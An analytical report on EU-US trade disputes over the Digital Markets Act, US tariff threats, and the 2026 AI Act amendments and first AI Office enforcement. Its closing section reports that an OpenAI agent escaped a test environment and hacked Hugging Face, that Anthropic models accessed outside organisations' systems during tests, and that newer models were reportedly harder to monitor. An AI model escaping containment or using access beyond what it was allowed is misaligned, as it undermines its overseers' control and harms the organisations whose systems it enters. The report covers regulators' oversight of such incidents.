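On 21 July Reuters published details of a letter to Trump from 25 Republican members of Congress, including Adrian Smith, who chairs the House trade subcommittee, and six of its other members. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that they wanted him to use "all available tools", including Section 301, if talks did not produce results quickly. They objected that the DMA would probably be extended to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services but not to their European and Chinese competitors. They also asked why Apple, Meta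 and Amazon were gatekeepers when the Chinese retailers Temu and AliExpress were not. Foo notes that gatekeeper status depends on the number of users in Europe.

The lawmakers also tried to prevent a fine for Google, but they were too late. On 23 July the Commission fined the company €890 million for two breaches of the DMA. It found that Google displayed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services more prominently in search results than rivals' services, and that it stopped developers on Google Play, its app store, from freely telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere. Google had 60 days to change both practices or face further penalties, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

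The fine was larger than the 2025 DMA fines on Apple and Meta combined, but only about 0.25% of the annual revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) gives as $403 billion. Ribera defended the fine by saying that products should succeed "because they're better", whoever owns the search engine. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied that the DMA was forcing the company to remove search features that Europeans liked, such as live hotel prices, and to weaken safety protections in its app store.

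Greer responded the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). He counted the fine as the third recent action against Google under the DMA, after two on Android and its search service. He called the earlier two "a de facto forced technology transfer". He said the US was trying to settle its concerns through dialogue, but that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, US trade representative says* (2026) interpreted the statement as a warning that the fine put the whole trade deal at risk.

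Greer did not define a ceasefire, but he presumably meant that the Commission should stop issuing DMA decisions while the two sides talked. A pause would have given the US much of what it wanted before the EU received anything, and would have benefited the US more the longer the talks lasted. The companies that complained about Google would also have had to wait for a result.

Trump went further on 24 July, announcing on his social network that the US would "immediately initiate" a Section 301 investigation into European fines on American companies. He promised that the penalties would be entirely reversed and said he expected "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU, according to *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* (Hallam, 2026). He complained, falsely, that the EU had issued its fines without explanation. The Commission had given its reasons in a press release the day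 before.

It is unclear whether Greer's office ever formally opened this investigation. Without it, Trump could not use Section 301 to carry out the threat. The Section 301 tariffs announced that week were over forced labour and came from the case opened in March.

The US also demanded changes to other European laws over the summer. CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026) reports that on 14 August the US urged the EU to loosen its rules on large companies' responsibility for their supply chains. The EU had made a promise on that subject in the Joint Statement, but it had never promised to change the DMA.

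### The warning of October 2026

In October the US again linked steel tariffs to digital rules. Politico reported that Washington would not lower its tariffs on EU steel and a range of other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA. Penfrat (2026), a digital rights advocate, quoted the article on Mastodon on 22 October. Politico cited two people with knowledge of a meeting the week before, at which the Commission had passed the message on to national governments. The Commission declined to comment.

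The account is therefore third-hand, and the Americans' exact words are unknown. It is plausible, though, because it matches what Lutnick said publicly in 2025 and what Greer said in July. The Commission also had no obvious reason to invent a demand that would make its own enforcement harder to defend to national governments.

If Politico's summary is accurate, the US demand had become more precise. Lutnick had left open whether he wanted new laws or gentler enforcement, while the October version concerned how the Commission applied one law. The Commission could meet that demand more easily, because it can close a case or accept a company's promises without a vote in the Parliament. But it would find such a deal harder to admit to, because it says it makes these decisions on legal grounds alone. The US also now had more to offer or withhold, because the warning covered other goods besides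 steel.

### The position in early December

In late November Greer proposed another set of tariffs on fourteen trading partners. Affected EU products would face a 15% rate, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Trumps Handelspolitik* (2026). The plan seems to have come out of the March case on surplus capacity, because the Commission responded by denying that Europe had structural surplus capacity. Gaveas (2026) adds in HuffPost Greece's *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* that the Commission insisted on the agreed 15% ceiling and that the EU could suspend its own concessions if the US exceeded it.

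The 2025 deal set an all-inclusive tariff ceiling of 15%. Whether the plan would break that ceiling depends on how the US combines its tariffs. Euronews' *États-Unis : Washington veut surtaxer de 15 % les produits de l'UE* (2026) describes the new 15% rate as a surcharge, which would take many goods over the ceiling if added to existing duties.

The EU's trade ministers met in Brussels on 30 November 2026, just over a year after their lunch with Lutnick. They reviewed relations with the US in the morning, and Greer joined them by video link in the afternoon to discuss "transatlantic trade cooperation", according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). Over lunch the ministers talked about trade with the members of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that doesn't include the US. The Council's summary mentions neither steel nor the DMA.

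Press reports disagreed about whether the US had already introduced the new tariffs. Dragu (2026), in *Miniștrii Comerțului din UE se reunesc la Bruxelles*, wrote on the day of the meeting that it had. Euronews had called them a proposal five days earlier, in *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026), and still described them as a threat on 1 December, in *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026). The 50% in that last headline was the rate Trump had set in June 2025, not a new increase. When the article appeared, the Commission's deadline for derivatives was thirty days away.

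## Whether the demand changed the AI Act

The Commission published its proposal to amend the AI Act five days before Lutnick made his offer, so the offer cannot have caused it. Earlier American pressure could have contributed, and an EU official said in early November 2025 that Brussels had been discussing the law with the Trump administration. But developments within Europe better explain the main change, a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and European companies and governments wanted more time.

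### What the Commission proposed

The AI Act's duties start in stages. High-risk systems sold on their own, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to come under the strictest rules on 2 August 2026. AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as toys, medical devices and machinery, was to follow a year later.

By then companies were supposed to have harmonised standards, which are technical specifications they can use to show that they meet an EU law's requirements. The AI Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system, for example, but a manufacturer needs more detail to know what to build and test. Without a standard, it would have to interpret the law itself and hope that the authorities agreed.

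The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November, tied the start of the high-risk rules to these standards. Once the Commission confirmed that enough standards, or substitutes such as guidelines, were available, the rules would apply to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, after six months and to AI in products after twelve. Even if the standards were not ready, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. The longest possible delay was 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products.

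The proposal also relaxed rules unrelated to standards. Companies would no longer have to make sure their staff understood AI, and the Commission and national governments would encourage training instead. A company that judged its own system exempt from the high-risk rules, for example because the system only did a narrow preparatory task, would no longer have to register it in an EU database. Developers could more easily use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias.

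Other changes would give the Commission more power. Its AI Office, which already supervised general-purpose AI models, would also supervise applications that a company builds on its own model. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a slide presentation for national officials on 21 November, gives ChatGPT as an example. The office would take over supervision of AI in the very large platforms and search engines that the DSA covers.

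The Commission carried out no impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". It estimated that they could save companies up to €429.5 million a year. Of this, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament research briefing, the delay to the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million, and dropping the duty to train staff would save €222.75 million.

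### From proposal to law

The member states agreed on their position on 13 March 2026. Five days later, two committees of the European Parliament adopted theirs by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and the full Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The EU published the AI omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk deadline.

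The law firm Cooley compares the final text with the original AI Act and, on several points, with the Commission's proposal. The main differences between proposal and law are these:

| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or substitutes are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
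| High-risk AI in regulated products | Twelve months after that confirmation; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | Six extra months | Four extra months, to 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy | No duty on companies | A softer duty on companies, with public support |
| Registering systems that their makers judge exempt | Abolished | Kept, with a simpler procedure |
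| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Allowed where necessary | Allowed only where strictly necessary |
| Prohibited practices | No additions | Two additions |
| AI Office's supervision of applications | Where one company makes both the model and the application | Extended to companies in the same group, with exceptions such as policing and banking |

The fixed dates gave companies certainty but removed any chance that the rules would start earlier if the standards were ready sooner. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta according to Niestadt, had asked for exactly these dates. Both dates were already in the proposal as final deadlines, so this was a smaller win than it appears. CCIA Europe also wanted a further six months for marking AI-generated content, but the final law gave companies less time for this than the Commission had offered.

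Two new bans made the AI Act stricter. One covers AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. A developer breaks the law if its system is made to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly do so without much modification and lacks adequate safeguards. According to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus*, the bans followed a scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which had produced sexualised images of women and minors.

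### Pressure, lobbying or late standards?

If pressure from the US government led to the proposal, the proposal should ease the duties that most affect American companies, especially those on general-purpose AI models. If corporate lobbying led to it, the changes should match what companies, including European manufacturers, had asked for. If late standards were the reason, the delay should cover the rules that depend on those standards and come in time for August 2026. More than one of these causes could have contributed, so the best evidence comes from the points where their predictions differ.

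Late standards best explain the timing and design of the delay. On 11 November 2025 Virkkunen told Euronews that the standards did not exist yet and "need to be ready one year before the next phase" (Kroet, *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*). By that measure they were already three months late. Many national governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission's original plan let the rules start early if the standards were ready, which would have been an odd choice if it had only wanted to give companies as much time as possible.

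The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gives the same two reasons for the heavier compliance burden. Official explanations can leave out political reasons. But according to Niestadt, Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank outside the Commission, also called the longer timetable reasonable.

National governments had been pushing in the same direction. In October 2025 EU leaders asked the Commission to simplify digital rules further. On 18 November, the day before the proposal, the French and German digital ministers backed a delay at a summit in Berlin, according to Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025). Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister, said uncertainty about the AI Act was slowing European innovation while the United States and China led the AI race. She was worried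 about American competition, which is a different motive from wanting to satisfy Washington.

Late standards do not explain dropping the duty to train staff or the registration of exempt systems. Lobbying and the Commission's general campaign to cut paperwork explain those changes better. Companies had also lobbied for the delay. The chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral AI, had asked earlier in 2025 for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act, Kroet reports. Meta and Alphabet had urged changes for months, according to Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025).

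This makes it hard to measure the influence of American companies separately, because they wanted much the same delay as Siemens. Relief for generative AI is a better test because it matters a great deal to the large American developers. *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, describes a draft leaked in early November that would have given developers with systems already on the market a one-year pause. The formal proposal would have given them six months to start marking AI-generated content, and the final law gave them four. If the US developers were pressing for more time on this, they got less at each stage.

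### American pressure before the visit

The US government had been pressing the EU over the AI Act for months before Lutnick came to Brussels. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped write the law were already worried that the EU might weaken it under pressure from the Trump administration and American lobbyists (Meyer, 2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). Reuters reported that the administration had also warned the EU against measures that could provoke trade tensions.

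The best evidence that US pressure had some effect is a senior EU official's remark in the Financial Times report that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington about possible changes to the AI Act and other digital laws while it worked on simplification. According to the report, Brussels also had a motive for giving way, because European officials had feared that Trump might cut off intelligence or weapons for Ukraine, or start a trade war, and were still wary of provoking him.

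"Engaging" could mean that the two sides negotiated over the text or only that the Commission told the Americans what it was planning. The official was anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Still, the remark is hard to dismiss because it came from the European side and did not help the Commission, which has repeatedly denied giving in to outside pressure.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier gave a different emphasis the same day, 7 November, saying that the Commission was hearing concerns "from the industry and from our member states", according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). Asked about American pressure, he said that the EU listened to concerns but that a non-EU country could not decide for it. His answer is compatible with the official's remark, because the EU could discuss the law with the Americans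 and still change it for its own reasons.

Press coverage often cited several causes together. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) attributes the pressure to American cloud companies, the Trump administration and European technology groups. Ara's *Brussels waters down AI law following pressure from Trump and big business* (2025) notes that the proposal came after Trump pressed allies to cut regulation. This timing is consistent with American influence but does not prove it, because the proposal also came after the Siemens letter, the missed deadline for standards and the request from EU leaders.

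The Commission would probably have proposed a delay without any American pressure, because it faced a fixed date in August 2026 and could not supply the standards in time. American pressure may have made it more willing to reopen the law and to add other relief to the delay, but nobody has shown that any particular amendment came from a US request.

### The negotiations of 2026

Lutnick's offer could still have affected the proposal afterwards. Some politicians may have presented a lighter AI Act as a way to improve relations with Washington, and others may have resisted it to avoid looking weak. But the issue that held up agreement in the spring concerned European industry.

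The Parliament wanted AI in products such as machinery, medical devices and toys to be regulated through the safety laws for those products instead of directly under the AI Act. Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary were among the countries opposed, according to Agence Europe. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said that his country favoured "simplification, but not deregulation". Germany wanted a narrower exemption that covered industrial regulation but kept the other products directly under the Act.

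Manufacturers supported the Parliament. The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published by the European Round Table for Industry, a group of large European companies, complains that manufacturers faced "a double or even triple layer of regulation" and asks the EU to move all products with their own safety laws into the lighter category. The signatories wanted a separate, quick law to postpone the deadlines, because an argument over products could otherwise delay the whole package past 2 August.

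The final compromise moved only machinery, whose makers will mostly follow the EU's machinery law instead of the AI Act. The Commission must add requirements for AI to that law. This was close to what Germany had asked for, and it helps the kind of industrial company Reiche had defended on the day of Lutnick's visit, but it does very little for Apple or Meta. The compromise also narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves a product's performance or convenience does not count as high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody.

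Niestadt's March survey of opinion covers telecoms companies, small businesses, American technology companies, consumer groups, doctors and data protection authorities. Several critics thought the changes went too far, including the consumer organisation BEUC, which objected to the delay and to the weaker duties on training and registration. The EU's data protection authorities supported some simplification but opposed ending registration, and the lawmakers restored it. These disputes within Europe over protection and cost account for most of the differences between the proposal and the law.

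Washington did not treat the AI omnibus as a concession that deserved lower metals tariffs either. In November, Virkkunen had described the planned delay to Lutnick and Greer, but the American warning reported in October 2026, after the law had changed, was about DMA enforcement.

### General-purpose models and the first enforcement

The AI omnibus kept the main duties on makers of general-purpose AI models, which have applied since August 2025. These rules matter most to large US developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so an EU trying to satisfy Washington would have had good reason to change them first. The original proposal made only a minor change to the rules, removing the Commission's power to give a voluntary code of practice for these models general validity across the EU.

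The delay also did not directly affect the Commission's enforcement powers over the models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out. These powers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test models, order a company to reduce risks and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit is well below the DMA's 10%, but it is also based on global revenue, a feature of European fines that Greer had criticised in Brussels.

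According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent model developers formal requests for information. Trump had threatened tariffs over the Google fine a month earlier. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some makers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing the models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that does not answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

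OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, soon received requests over incidents involving their models. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment in the summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

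In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow these requests with tests, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

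Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies, so the AI Act had not yet led to an investigation or a fine comparable to those under the DMA.

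An investigation might also fail on legal grounds. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. The limits of the exemption were already unclear in November 2025, when the Commission promised in its AI omnibus proposal to prioritise guidance on it.
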